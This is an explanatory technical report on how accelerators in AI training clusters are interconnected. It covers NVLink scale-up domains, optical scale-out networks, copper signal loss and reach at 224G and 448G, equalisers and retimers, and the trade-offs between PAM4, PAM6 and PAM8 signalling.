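# Interconnect bandwidth and the size of AI clusters: copper links, optical links and the growth of training compute

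## How the chips in an AI cluster are connected

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the processors in a computer system can pass data to one another. It matters for artificial intelligence because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so companies use clusters of many connected accelerators. Accelerators are chips that specialise in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

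*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many NVIDIA H100 GPUs it takes to train Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Storing the parameters and their working data takes at least 102 GPUs. Finishing the arithmetic within 60 days takes about 18,500, if they run at 40% of their peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000. The percentage of peak speed that a cluster achieves is called its utilisation. Slow links lower utilisation because GPUs sit idle while they wait for the data they need next.

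The fastest links between accelerators run over copper wire, which covers less distance as the speed per wire rises. Interconnect bandwidth might therefore cap the size of clusters and slow the growth of training compute, the total arithmetic used to train one model, although copper joins only some of the chips in a cluster.

### From one GPU to another

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. According to NVIDIA, the rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, nine switch trays, and a cartridge of copper cables that connects them. Each switch tray holds two switch chips. Every GPU has 18 ports for NVLink, NVIDIA's own interconnect, and each port connects to a different switch chip.

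Suppose one GPU has computed a block of numbers that a GPU in another tray needs. Inside the first GPU, the bits move along many slow parallel wires. At the edge of the chip, a circuit called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) packs them into one very fast serial stream, called a lane. The SerDes sends the stream as a changing voltage over a wire pair, two conductors that together carry one signal. A Blackwell NVLink has two lanes in each direction, each running at 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s), according to *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024). The GPU can spread the block over all 18 of its NVLinks.

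The signal then crosses seven stretches of metal. Wang and Venkataraman (2025), in *An AI System View on 448Gbps Signaling*, gave lengths for a generic AI rack of the kind their employer, Meta, uses:

- 15 mm of wiring in the package that holds the GPU
- 2.5 inches of trace on the circuit board
- 250 mm of cable above the board
- 1,350 mm of cable at the back of the rack
- 600 mm of cable on the switch side
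- 5 inches of trace on the switch's board
- 50 mm of wiring in the switch chip's package

That adds up to about two and a half metres.

At the far end, a second SerDes turns the voltage back into slow parallel bits. No separate wire carries a clock signal, so the SerDes takes its timing from the voltage changes in the data. A long run of zeros would contain no changes, so the sender first mixes the data with a pseudo-random sequence, as Finn explains in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*. The switch chip forwards the bits to the port for the destination GPU, and they travel to that GPU through another pair of SerDes. One transfer within the rack thus passes through four SerDes and about five metres of copper.

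Data going to a GPU in another rack leave through a network card. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a later version of the same rack, provides 800 Gb/s of network connectivity for each GPU. A cable carries the data from the card to a first-layer switch, which passes them up to a second layer of switches. Another first-layer switch then passes them down to the destination's network card. The largest clusters add a third layer of switches. Most of these cables are optical, with a transceiver at one end that converts the electrical signal into light and another at the far end that converts it back. Marvell, which makes chips for optical links, notes that some operators still use copper for the short links nearest the accelerators.

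### Scale-up domains and scale-out networks

The chips inside the rack form a scale-up domain, which *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) defines as a set of GPUs connected by a high-bandwidth fabric within one physical enclosure. A slower scale-out network connects these domains into a cluster. The names come from the old choice between buying one bigger server (scaling up) and buying more servers (scaling out).

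The table compares fifth-generation NVLink in an NVL72 rack with a current scale-out network. The distances and delays are the general ranges Wang and Venkataraman give for each kind of network.

| | Scale-up domain | Scale-out network |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per GPU, each direction | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s |
| Accelerators joined | 72 | 100,000 or more |
| Distance spanned | 1 to 2 metres | up to kilometres |
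| Delay | hundreds of nanoseconds to microseconds | microseconds to hundreds of microseconds |
| Usual medium | copper | mostly optical fibre |
| Route between two GPUs | one switch | often several switches, with links that other traffic shares |

Sharing network links matters because training software often has to wait for the slowest of many simultaneous transfers. The delay between two GPUs is nearly uniform inside the rack, but in the scale-out network it varies with the route and the other traffic on it.

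Scale-up domains vary in size, and the figure of 72 applies to only one design. Xu and colleagues define a domain by how far the fabric can sustain the bandwidth and delay that a given workload needs, rather than by a number of chips. Google wires its TPUs directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so a message to a distant chip has to hop across the chips in between. One such system, Ironwood, joins up to 9,216 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 accelerators over optical links, and NVIDIA plans a domain of 1,152 GPUs.

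### Units, and a factor of two

Published bandwidths for the same chip often differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they count one direction or both. NVIDIA lists Blackwell's NVLink at 1,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s), which is the total for both directions, while SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, lists 900 GB/s, which is the bandwidth in one direction. A byte is eight bits, so 900 GB/s is 7.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). This is the combined bandwidth of 18 links with two lanes each, at 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per lane.

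The double counting misleads most when someone compares the two networks. Vendors usually quote network cards in one direction, so comparing NVLink's 1,800 GB/s with a card's 100 GB/s makes NVLink look eighteen times faster when it is nine times faster. Double counting also confuses comparisons between generations, because 900 GB/s is Blackwell's bandwidth in one direction but that of its predecessor, Hopper, in both directions combined. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which still has 72 GPUs per rack, NVIDIA gives 3 TB/s of NVLink and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU. Both figures combine the two directions, so the bandwidth in each direction is 12 Tb/s for NVLink and 1.8 Tb/s for the network, a ratio of a little under seven. Bandwidths below are for one direction unless marked otherwise.

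The symbol rate of a link is the number of times per second that the sender sets a new voltage. Today's fastest lanes use four voltage levels (a scheme called PAM4), so each symbol carries two bits. Wang and Venkataraman give the raw speed of such a lane as 212.5 Gb/s, which is more than the nominal 200 Gb/s because the lane also carries extra bits for correcting errors. Engineers usually call this class of lane 224G. At two bits per symbol, 212.5 Gb/s is 106.25 billion symbols per second, so each symbol lasts less than ten trillionths of a second.

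The fastest pattern a lane can carry alternates between high and low with each symbol, so one full wave takes two symbols. The frequency of this wave, called the Nyquist frequency, is half the symbol rate, here about 53 gigahertz. It is the highest frequency that the copper has to carry well.

A signal weakens as it travels, and engineers measure this insertion loss in decibels (dB). The loss is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of power sent to power received. A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power, and 30 dB leaves a thousandth, or about a thirtieth of the voltage. Losses along a path add up, so 10 dB on a board and 20 dB in a cable make 30 dB. Wang and Venkataraman put the loss between a switch chip and a pluggable optical module, a removable transceiver at the front of the switch, at 28 to 32 dB for a 224G lane.

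The heat that links produce depends on the energy they use per bit, measured in picojoules (pJ/bit). A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule and a terabit is a trillion bits, so 1 pJ/bit at 1 Tb/s is one watt. NVIDIA doesn't publish the energy per bit of Blackwell's NVLink, so Finn estimates its power using 4 pJ/bit, the figure Marvell gives for its own long-reach SerDes. At 14.4 Tb/s per GPU, counting both directions, that is about 58 watts. SemiAnalysis lists the GB300's chip at 1,400 watts, so the links would take roughly 4% of that.

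### Why the chips exchange data during training

Training repeats one step many times. The model processes a batch of text, and the software measures the error, computes the gradient (how a small change in each parameter would affect the error), adjusts the parameters and starts again. Engineers divide this work among chips in four ways and usually combine several. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own part of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients at every step to keep the copies identical. Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. One group computes the early layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next layers. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer, and the chips have to combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts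 models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts. Each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few experts, so the software sends it to the chips that hold them and brings the result back.

Tensor and expert parallelism need the fastest links because their exchanges happen repeatedly inside the layers, and the next calculation often cannot start until they finish. Data parallelism moves a lot of data, but only once per step, and the chips can compute during part of the exchange. In an example by Xu and colleagues, eight chips share each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, and each chip has to send at roughly 1.9 to 3.8 Tb/s to finish one exchange in one to two milliseconds. Handing activations from one pipeline stage to the next in the same time takes a little over half that rate and happens far less often. For expert parallelism in DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese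 model, they estimate 0.9 to 1.9 Tb/s if an exchange takes half a millisecond to one millisecond. All of these rates exceed the 0.8 Tb/s of a scale-out port and are well below NVLink's 7.2 Tb/s. The researchers assumed the exchange times, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

### One question in three forms

A training run does not have to fit inside one scale-up domain. Meta cut each layer of Llama 3.1 405B into eight slices and divided the layers among 16 groups of eight GPUs, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. Xu and colleagues estimate that a 60-day run would need about 145 such copies. Only communication within each group depended on the fastest links, and an NVLink domain in the H100 generation contains eight GPUs.

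Developers can also train with a small NVLink domain by sending the demanding exchanges over the slower network, though this slows training. DeepSeek spread the experts of its mixture-of-experts model across 64 GPUs in eight servers, so many tokens had to leave their server to reach an expert. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster with eight GPUs per NVLink domain and an 800 Gb/s port for each GPU. Any parallel group wider than eight has to cross the scale-out network there, and the paper warns against comparing its measurements directly with results from an NVL72.

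Concerns about interconnect bandwidth therefore fall into three questions. The first is how many chips engineers can join at full speed in a scale-up domain. That number depends directly on how far copper links can reach, how many wires fit into a rack and how many ports a switch has. Optical links could extend the domain, but they would use more power and cost more.

The size of a cluster depends on how many domains one scale-out network can join. Copper's reach has little effect on this, since most of that network already runs over fibre. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 needs about 1,400 racks, and the cables inside each rack don't prevent an operator from adding more. Adding racks is difficult because it requires extra layers of switches and more power, and because cables fail. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes networks for single training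 jobs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and reports that some links are always faulty at that scale.

The last question is how large a cluster can get before additional chips stop being useful for a training run. The answer depends on how much data the training method has to move, how long the chips wait for it, and how far developers can change the method to suit the network. It is also the hardest to measure. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) treats how much network performance AI workloads need as an open question, and notes that testing a single network configuration on a production-scale job takes thousands of GPU-hours. Anyone arguing that copper's short reach slows the growth of training compute must show that small domains waste so much of the chips' time that adding more domains cannot make up the loss.

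## Why a faster copper link is a shorter one

Copper limits the size of most scale-up domains, and in recent generations each doubling of the lane rate has shortened the reach of a copper link by about a metre. This is because copper weakens high frequencies more than low ones, and doubling the rate at the same number of voltage levels doubles the Nyquist frequency, from about 27 GHz for a 112G lane to 53 GHz at 224G and 106 GHz at 448G.

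### How copper weakens a signal

Part of the loss is ordinary electrical resistance. A rapidly alternating current's own magnetic field pushes it into a layer near the wire's surface, which gets thinner as the frequency rises. In copper this layer is about 0.3 micrometres deep at 53 GHz and 0.2 at 106 GHz. The resistance and the resulting loss in decibels therefore grow roughly with the square root of frequency, so conductor loss roughly doubles when the frequency quadruples.

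The insulation around the conductors also absorbs energy. The signal's electric field pulls the charges in the material back and forth, and each cycle turns a small, nearly constant fraction of the energy into heat. The loss in the insulation therefore grows in proportion to frequency.

A real cable has both kinds of loss, so its total loss should rise faster than the square root of frequency but more slowly than frequency itself. *Copper Interconnect for 400 Gb/s Signaling for AI Networks* (Huff, 2025) presents estimates by the connector maker TE Connectivity of about 14 dB per metre of cable at 85 GHz and 17 dB at 112 GHz, which fit this pattern. The frequency rises by 32% and the loss by 21%, compared with 15% if loss grew only with the square root of frequency. At 17 dB per metre, 2% of the signal's power remains after one metre and 0.04% after two.

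Joints in the link cause echoes. Part of the wave bounces back wherever the geometry of the conductors changes, such as at a solder ball, a plated hole through a board or a connector. A second bounce sends it forward again, and it reaches the receiver late, on top of another symbol. Venkataraman and Wang (2025), in *AI Systems and Interconnects*, modelled a 448G link for Meta in which echoes from the connectors at either end of a 30 cm cable arrived more than 400 symbols late. Small mechanical errors can also degrade the signal. Huff presents results from Gus Panella of Molex, another connector maker, who modelled a backplane connector that stops 1 mm short of its seat. The gap changed the loss by 1.5 dB and the crosstalk, the signal that leaks in from neighbouring pairs, by 12 to 14 dB.

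Crosstalk grows with frequency and does the most harm on long links, where a strong transmitter may sit beside a receiver whose own signal is a hundred times weaker. A mismatch in length between the two conductors of a pair also degrades the signal. At 448G with four voltage levels, a symbol lasts about 4.5 picoseconds, in which the signal travels roughly a millimetre, so a mismatch of only a fraction of a millimetre puts the two halves of the signal out of step.

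Connectors set the sharpest limit. When a plug is in its socket, the contacts touch slightly behind the tip, and the metal beyond that point forms a stub. Part of the signal runs into the stub and reflects off its end. At the frequency where the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long, the reflected wave has travelled half a wavelength further than the rest of the signal and cancels it. At 90 GHz, a quarter of a wavelength is well under a millimetre.

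Liu, Tracy and colleagues (2025) place this problem above about 90 GHz in *Next Generation CEI-448G Framework*, a document from the Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), the industry body that writes specifications for these links. In Molex's *Performance Analysis of Various Modulation Techniques Over 448Gbps Channels in Data Centers*, the steep drop comes near 80 GHz, and trimming a few tenths of a millimetre from the contacts and their solder pads moves it higher. TE Connectivity has since measured a half-metre cable assembly with no resonance below 105 GHz, which is almost enough for a 448G lane with four signal levels. Using more levels would lower the frequency that the connector has to pass.

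### What equalisation restores

Copper weakens high frequencies most, so a sharp step in voltage arrives as a slow ramp, and each symbol spills into the next ones. Equalisers reverse this by rebalancing the frequencies. The transmitter cannot raise the fast parts of the signal above its maximum voltage swing, so it sends the slow parts at reduced voltage. At the receiver, an analogue filter amplifies the high frequencies, and a digital filter adds weighted copies of neighbouring samples to cancel the remaining spill.

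The receiver's filters amplify noise along with the signal. Simulations by TE Connectivity and the chip maker Semtech, presented by Huff, start from a swing of 800 millivolts. After 40 dB of loss, the fastest component arrives at 8 millivolts, and with four signal levels the gap between neighbouring levels is less than 3 millivolts. Amplifying by a hundred restores the 800 millivolts but also multiplies the crosstalk and the receiver's electronic noise at those frequencies by a hundred. Each further decibel of correction raises that noise by another decibel, so beyond some loss more amplification stops helping.

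Two other techniques avoid some of this. A decision-feedback equaliser subtracts the spill of symbols that the receiver has already decoded, which adds no noise, but a wrong decision makes the next subtraction wrong too, so errors tend to come in bursts. Maximum likelihood sequence detection compares whole sequences of possible symbols with the incoming waveform and picks the most likely, but it needs more computation and therefore more power.

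The receiver can still make some mistakes because forward error correction repairs them. The OIF's long-reach specifications allow one wrong bit in 10,000 before correction and about one in a thousand trillion after it. Liu and colleagues doubt that a 448G link with 40 dB of loss can meet the limit before correction, and expect it to need a stronger code. Klempa, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OIF CEI-448Gbps Fast and Furious Signaling Spec Development*, list coding options with delays of 50 to 200 nanoseconds, which is a lot for a scale-up network, where delays start at a few hundred nanoseconds.

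### Loss budgets and reach by generation

A link's loss budget is the largest loss at which it still meets its error limit. The table gives the OIF's long-reach specifications, which cover cables within a rack.

| Lane | Frequency | Loss budget | Cable reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56G | 14 GHz | 30 dB, package to package | 3 m |
| 112G | 28 GHz | 28 dB, package to package | 2 m |
| 224G | 56 GHz | 40 dB, chip to chip | 1 m |
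| 448G | undecided | goal: more than 40 dB | goal: more than 1 m |

The budget jumps to 40 dB mostly because the third figure includes the wiring inside the chip packages, which the first two leave out. Venkataraman and Wang put the packages' share at 25 to 30% in current racks, or 10 to 12 dB, which leaves 28 to 30 dB for everything else. That remainder has barely changed in three generations while the frequency has quadrupled, so the cable has become shorter.

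Reach also falls faster than the loss per metre rises, because the cable can use only the part of the loss budget that the packages and connectors leave. Zebian (2025), in *Interconnect trends for AI datacenters*, sketched a future link of this class for OpenAI with a generous budget of 45 dB. At 71 GHz, the package, connectors and internal cable at each end take 18 dB, leaving 9 dB for the cable between them. At 85 GHz, each end takes 21 dB, leaving 3 dB. Thick backplane cable loses about 8 dB per metre at 75 GHz, by Venkataraman and Wang's figures, so this 20% rise in frequency cuts the reach by about two-thirds, from a little over a metre to about 35 centimetres.

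The path from a switch chip to a pluggable module, by contrast, stays roughly 25 centimetres long, so each generation has to tolerate more loss. The loss rose from about 22 dB at 112G to 28 to 32 dB on today's 224G lanes, and Wang and Venkataraman tentatively estimated 40 dB for 448G. At 40 dB, the path to the switch's front panel would lose as much signal as today's specification allows for a whole link inside a rack. TE Connectivity's lower estimate, about 28 dB with four signal levels, assumes a cable from the chip package in place of the board traces.

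### One metre or two

Wang and Venkataraman's path from a GPU to a switch chip, about two and a half metres long in all, seems to contradict a limit of one metre at 224G. The length and the loss lie in different places along it. Blackburn, in *The 1.2-Meter Challenge*, gives the loss at 53 GHz as 10.23 dB per metre for 30-gauge cable and 7.14 dB for the thicker 26-gauge. Assuming the first in the trays and the second in the backplane, a 40 dB budget divides roughly like this:

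| Part of the path | Length | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring in the two chip packages | 65 mm | 10 to 12 dB |
| Traces on the two boards, and all connectors | 190 mm | 10 to 12 dB |
| Cables inside the GPU and switch trays | 850 mm | about 9 dB |
| Backplane cable | 1,350 mm | about 10 dB |

The figure for boards and connectors is what remains of the 40 dB. Even so, the cables make up 90% of the length but cause less than half of the loss.

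Estimates of reach differ mostly because people measure different things. The OIF's one metre is the length of a cable that has to work between boards from different makers. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, likewise put the reach of a passive cable (one with no powered parts) at just under a metre for 200 Gb/s. Venkataraman and Wang count all the cable between two chips in a rack and get close to two metres in the worst case. A company that designs the boards, cables and rack together can reduce signal loss on the boards, which allows a longer cable.

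Forecasts for 448G differ more. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) predicts that passive copper will reach only tens of centimetres. The paper comes from Lightmatter, which sells optical links, and gives no calculation for that figure. Companies that sell copper parts are more hopeful. TE Connectivity and Semtech simulated a one-metre passive cable and found two or three errors per 100,000 bits with six or eight voltage levels, but an error rate of 14% with four. *The Path to 448G in Support of Next Generation AI* (Liu, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated four-level link that just passed at 1.2 metres. The connectors probably explain the difference. TE Connectivity's cable plugs into a front panel at each end and loses about 4 dB per connector, while the 1.2-metre cable runs straight from one chip package to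 the other.

Venkataraman and Wang modelled the harder case of replacing Meta's present rack links at the same reach, with 1.6 metres of cable and no board traces. The signal fell 0.1 to 1.9 dB short of the required margin over noise. Marvell analysed the same link and found 1 to 2.4 dB to spare, while Broadcom found that it would need an additional error-correcting code. Huff and Klempa and colleagues present measurements only up to half a metre. A one-metre passive link at 448G therefore looks possible with a carefully designed path, but the margin is thin, and the two metres of today's racks would need further improvements.

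### Cleaner paths

Board makers can reduce loss with better insulators and smoother copper. Smoothness matters because at these frequencies the current runs so close to the surface that it follows every microscopic bump. According to Molex's *Beyond 224G*, very smooth copper is more likely to peel away from the board, so manufacturers need special bonding films, and they mix Teflon-based insulators with ordinary fibreglass to keep the board stiff. Still, TE Connectivity considers routing through the board unworkable at 448G.

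The usual alternative is to carry the signal in cables above the board. Meta's current trays already do this for 850 mm of the path, leaving 190 mm to traces. These cables add cost and assembly work. Thicker cable lowers the loss further, since a wider wire has more surface to carry the current. Over 1.75 metres, Blackburn calculates a loss of 12.5 dB for 26-gauge cable and almost 18 dB for the thinner 30-gauge. But a bundle of 64 pairs of the thicker cable is about 50% larger in cross-section and needs wider bends, in a space it shares with power bars and cooling pipes. Blackburn has seen rack designs that would have needed a complete mechanical redesign to fit it.

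Co-packaged copper attaches the cable to the chip's package, so the signal bypasses the board, the solder balls under the package and the holes beneath them. The spacing of the balls limits the signal's frequency. Panel slides by Liu and colleagues give a cutoff of 72 GHz for balls 0.8 mm apart and 115 GHz for balls 0.5 mm apart. Klempa and colleagues show a measured loss of about 15 dB at 100 GHz for a half-metre cable attached this way. Kalnoskas (2026) reports that the connector maker Samtec developed one version for the package and another for the board beside it, expecting customers to prefer the second. Customers chose the first because, at 224G, even the short trace between connector and chip lost too much of the signal.

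Co-packaged copper does not improve the wiring inside the package, which is now the worst part of the path. In Venkataraman and Wang's 448G model, 53 mm of package wiring loses about 9 dB at 75 GHz, more than a full metre of backplane cable. The connectors also take up room, so the package must be larger. Only thin cable fits on the package, and it loses nearly twice as much per metre as backplane cable, so Meta wants an adapter that joins thin cable to thick. Wang and Venkataraman list connector robustness, the difficulty of mounting and the small choice of suppliers as open problems. A damaged connector is also more serious on an expensive chip's package than on a board. The main saving is a simpler and much cheaper circuit board.

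### Stronger receivers

A better receiver extends reach without changing the cable. In 2026, Marvell and the cable maker Luxshare-Tech showed a 224G link with 0.75 m of thin cable at each end and a metre of backplane cable between them. The total loss was 48 dB, 8 dB more than the OIF's budget, so only about one part in 63,000 of the power gets through. The lanes still made as few as one error in 100 billion bits. The demonstration ran eight lanes, while a rack has thousands, and each has to work despite heat, ageing and manufacturing variation.

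A switch chip with 512 such lanes moves 102.4 Tb/s, so at Marvell's 4 pJ/bit its links would use about 400 watts, and each picojoule that engineers save is worth about 100. Much of this energy goes into correcting the cable's loss. Kohli and Teissier estimate 3.5 pJ/bit at 200 Gb/s to get a signal from the processor to a module at the edge of the board, and 5 pJ/bit to send it through a metre of passive cable. The OIF panel's projections for 448G show the same dependence on distance:

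| Longest distance | Expected loss | Energy target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | about 15 dB | 0.5 pJ/bit |
| 220 mm | 30 to 35 dB | 0.8 pJ/bit |
| 500 mm | 30 to 35 dB | 1.8 pJ/bit |
| 1,000 mm | 35 to 40 dB | 2.5 pJ/bit |

These targets assume the most advanced chip processes of 2026 and 2027, and the last target is about half of what Kohli and Teissier give for a metre today. Progress at that pace is uncertain. Liu and colleagues note that bandwidth grew 80-fold and interconnect power 22-fold from 2010 to 2022, so energy per bit fell by a factor of about 3.6. Zebian says it has plateaued.

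### Retimers and active cables

When a passive link loses too much signal, engineers can put a powered chip in the middle. A redriver amplifies and equalises the signal but does not decode it, so noise from the first half of the link continues into the second. A retimer decodes the bits and sends them as a new signal, which gives each half of the link its own loss budget. Active copper cables have redrivers built in, and active electrical cables have retimers.

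Estimates of the energy a retimer adds differ widely. Kohli and Teissier estimate 1.1 pJ/bit for three metres at 200 Gb/s. Wang and Venkataraman expect a retimer to double the link's SerDes power, since it needs its own receiver and transmitter. Retimers on every link in an NVL72 rack would add about 1.1 kW by the first estimate and about 4 kW by the second, taking Marvell's figure of 4 pJ/bit for the SerDes. The rack's power budget of about 120 kW can accommodate either.

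Faults are a stronger reason to avoid retimers. Wang and Venkataraman note that retimers double the number of links that operators have to tune and monitor, and raise the risk of link flaps, where a connection drops and comes back. A single failure can send a whole training run back to its last saved state. A cable backplane also has no circuit board to mount retimers on, and technicians cannot easily service a backplane that contains powered chips. Meta would rather put any retimers in the switch trays, where the cables are longer.

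Few links need a retimer. Kohli and Teissier count over 5,000 cables in an NVL72, with a combined length of 3.2 km, or about 0.6 m each on average. Blackburn, whose employer Astera Labs sells retimers, compares rack designs that use 512 retimers with designs that use 183, placed only where signal loss requires them.

Bentham (2026), in *DesignCon 2026*, argues that most links need only a redriver, which uses less power and adds less delay. Bentham works for Semtech, which sells redrivers, but other companies support the idea. AMD, Dell and NVIDIA joined Semtech in founding a group to make active copper cables from different makers work together. In simulations by TE Connectivity and Semtech, a redriver cut the error rate on a one-metre 448G cable with six voltage levels from 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million, and the engineers expect reach to extend to two metres. With four levels, a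 redriver at each end cut the error rate only from 14% to 7%, which is still far too high for error correction to repair.

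## Sending more bits through the same wire pair

Copper loses more signal as the frequency rises, so engineers look for ways to double the data rate of a wire pair without doubling the signal's Nyquist frequency. They can use more voltage levels, so that each symbol carries more bits, or they can send in both directions over the same pair at once. Extra levels are closer together, so noise causes more errors. Two-way signalling keeps the levels and the frequency as they are, but each receiver has to recover a faint incoming signal while its own chip transmits a strong one on the same wires.

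### Four, six or eight voltage levels

A lane's symbol rate is its bit rate divided by the number of bits in each symbol. A symbol with four signal levels (PAM4) carries two bits, because two bits have four possible combinations, and one with eight levels (PAM8) carries three. Six levels (PAM6) would in theory give 2.58 bits, which is awkward to encode, so designers group PAM6 symbols in twos. Two symbols have 36 combinations, and 32 of them are enough to represent five bits, or 2.5 bits per symbol.

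The table shows this for a 448 Gb/s lane. Symbol rates are in gigabaud (GBd), or billions of symbols per second, and the sixteen-level case is included for comparison.

| Format | Bits per symbol | Symbol rate | Nyquist frequency | Noise penalty against PAM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM4 | 2 | 224 GBd | 112 GHz | none |
| PAM6 | 2.5 | 179.2 GBd | 89.6 GHz | 4.4 dB |
| PAM8 | 3 | 149.3 GBd | 74.7 GHz | 7.4 dB |
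| PAM16 | 4 | 112 GBd | 56 GHz | 14.0 dB |

An Ethernet lane of this class needs only about 425 Gb/s, including error-correcting bits. At that rate, the Nyquist frequencies of the first three formats are about 106, 85 and 71 GHz, and some studies use these lower figures.

The noise penalty comes from the spacing of the voltage levels. A transmitter has a fixed maximum voltage swing, which M levels divide into M − 1 equal gaps. PAM4 has three gaps and PAM6 has five, so a PAM6 gap is three-fifths as wide, and noise three-fifths as large is enough to cause a wrong decision. Decibels measure power ratios, and power grows with the square of the voltage, so the penalty relative to PAM4 is 20 × log10((M − 1)/3), which is 4.4 dB for PAM6 and 7.4 dB for PAM8.

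Broadcom's slides in Klempa and colleagues give smaller penalties, 3.6 and 6.1 dB, probably because they compare the formats at equal average power. A signal with more levels spends less time at the extremes, so it has less average power at the same voltage swing. A comparison at equal average power leaves out that loss. Copper transmitters are limited by their maximum swing, so the larger penalties describe them better.

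Using more signal levels greatly increases errors. Molex's *Performance Evaluation and Modulation Strategies for 448G Interconnects* compares the formats at a signal-to-noise ratio of 19 dB, where the error rate is about one bit in 40,000 for PAM4, three in 1,000 for PAM6 and 15 in 1,000 for PAM8.

### When the lower frequency repays the penalty

PAM6 is worth using when the copper loses at least 4.4 dB less at 90 GHz than at 112 GHz. TE Connectivity estimates that a metre of cable loses 17 dB at 112 GHz and about 14.5 dB at 90 GHz. PAM6 therefore saves about 2.5 dB per metre and breaks even at about 1.8 metres, or on any link that loses roughly 30 dB at 112 GHz. PAM8 saves more per metre but has a larger penalty, so it breaks even at nearly the same loss.

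This estimate favours PAM6 too much because it assumes the receiver suffers the full loss at the Nyquist frequency, although most of the signal lies at lower frequencies and loses less. In a receiver with ideal decision feedback, the effective loss is closer to the average loss in decibels across the band, which for this cable is about 60% of the loss at the Nyquist frequency. PAM6 then saves only about 1.5 dB per metre. It also gains about 1 dB because its slower receiver admits less noise. Together these corrections move the break-even point to about 40 dB, the most that today's long-reach specification allows.

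Both calculations assume that loss rises smoothly with frequency. This assumption fails for connectors, whose loss climbs steeply above a certain frequency. A link that stops working at 95 GHz cannot carry 448G PAM4 at any length.

### What the channel studies found

Engineers rate a simulated link by its channel operating margin, the ratio in decibels of the usable signal to the combined noise, echoes, crosstalk and timing errors. A link normally passes with a margin of 3 dB or more.

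Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran such simulations at Intel in *TX/RX, Channel, and Signaling Investigations at 448 Gbps*. They started from models of 224G links with one-metre cables and stretched them in frequency, producing 39 test channels for each format. Where the channel had more than enough bandwidth, PAM4 passed with up to 37 to 39 dB of loss between the two chips, and PAM6 with up to 31 to 33 dB. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how much circuits will improve.

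The engineers then added a filter that cuts off almost as abruptly as a real connector. With the cut-off at 112 GHz, PAM4 still tolerated about 38 dB of loss. With the cut-off at 97.6 GHz, the loss at PAM4's Nyquist frequency exceeded 70 dB and PAM4 could not work, while PAM6 tolerated 30 to 33 dB. They noted that the connectors of the time, which cut off at about 80 GHz, would not have supported PAM6 either.

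Intel's figures seem to give PAM4 an advantage of 6 dB or more over PAM6, but each limit appears to apply at the format's own Nyquist frequency. A cable whose loss rises smoothly with frequency and reaches 38 dB at PAM4's 112 GHz loses about 32 dB at PAM6's 90 GHz, which is roughly PAM6's limit. The two formats therefore perform almost equally on the same cable.

Engineers at MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, found little difference between the formats on more realistic links, as reported in the Ethernet Alliance's *400G Electrical Signaling For AI Networks* (2025). They used Luxshare's channel models of co-packaged copper and scaled the circuits' speed and noise to each format.

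| Link | Format | Loss at Nyquist frequency | Margin (3 dB passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm of cable | PAM4 | 26.2 dB | 4.28 dB |
| 200 mm of cable | PAM6 | 20.5 dB | 4.51 dB |
| 600 mm of cable | PAM4 | 41.4 dB | 1.44 dB |
| 600 mm of cable | PAM6 | 32.3 dB | 2.01 dB |

PAM6 did slightly better on both links, but neither format passed at 600 mm without stronger error correction. The margins depend on circuits that are not yet in production. With the timing jitter of today's 200G designs, PAM6's margin on the short link falls from 4.5 to 2.8 dB. MediaTek concluded that choosing between the formats requires more channel data.

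Connectors are a greater limitation on the path from a switch chip to a pluggable module. Molex studied this path using its own co-packaged copper connectors, 300 or 500 mm of cable and a standard module connector. The loss rose steeply near 90 GHz, so Molex ruled out PAM4. PAM6 had 1.6 to 1.8 dB of margin over what its error limit required. PAM8 had only 0 to 0.2 dB, which leaves almost nothing for interference or an unsteady power supply. Molex, which sells connectors, proposes changing the module standard to raise the cut-off frequency, including making the contact pads 0.2 mm shorter and setting tighter limits on how far the contacts may slide.

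Unevenly spaced voltage levels cause a further loss. A transmitter's amplifier compresses the highest and lowest voltages, which shrinks the outer gaps. Synopsys, which licenses SerDes designs, pointed out at the same Ethernet Alliance event that the standard margin calculation understates this effect. If PAM4's levels should sit at 1 and 3 and the outer one reaches only 2.85, the level is 5% too low but the gap is 7.5% too narrow. The same distortion makes PAM6's outer gap about 10% too narrow. The standard calculation therefore overstates the margin by 0.23 dB for PAM4 and 0.46 dB for PAM6, enough to cancel PAM6's small lead on MediaTek's short link.

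PAM6 also needs a more complicated receiver. Rajendiran (2025) explains in *448G* that a receiver that corrects for the previous symbol has to allow for 36 possible transitions between levels, against 16 for PAM4. In a common fast design, the number of comparators grows in the same proportion. Synopsys and the connector maker Samtec analysed 12 layouts for the path through a host system, accounting for crosstalk, jitter, noise and uneven levels. Synopsys has still found no clear implementation advantage for either format.

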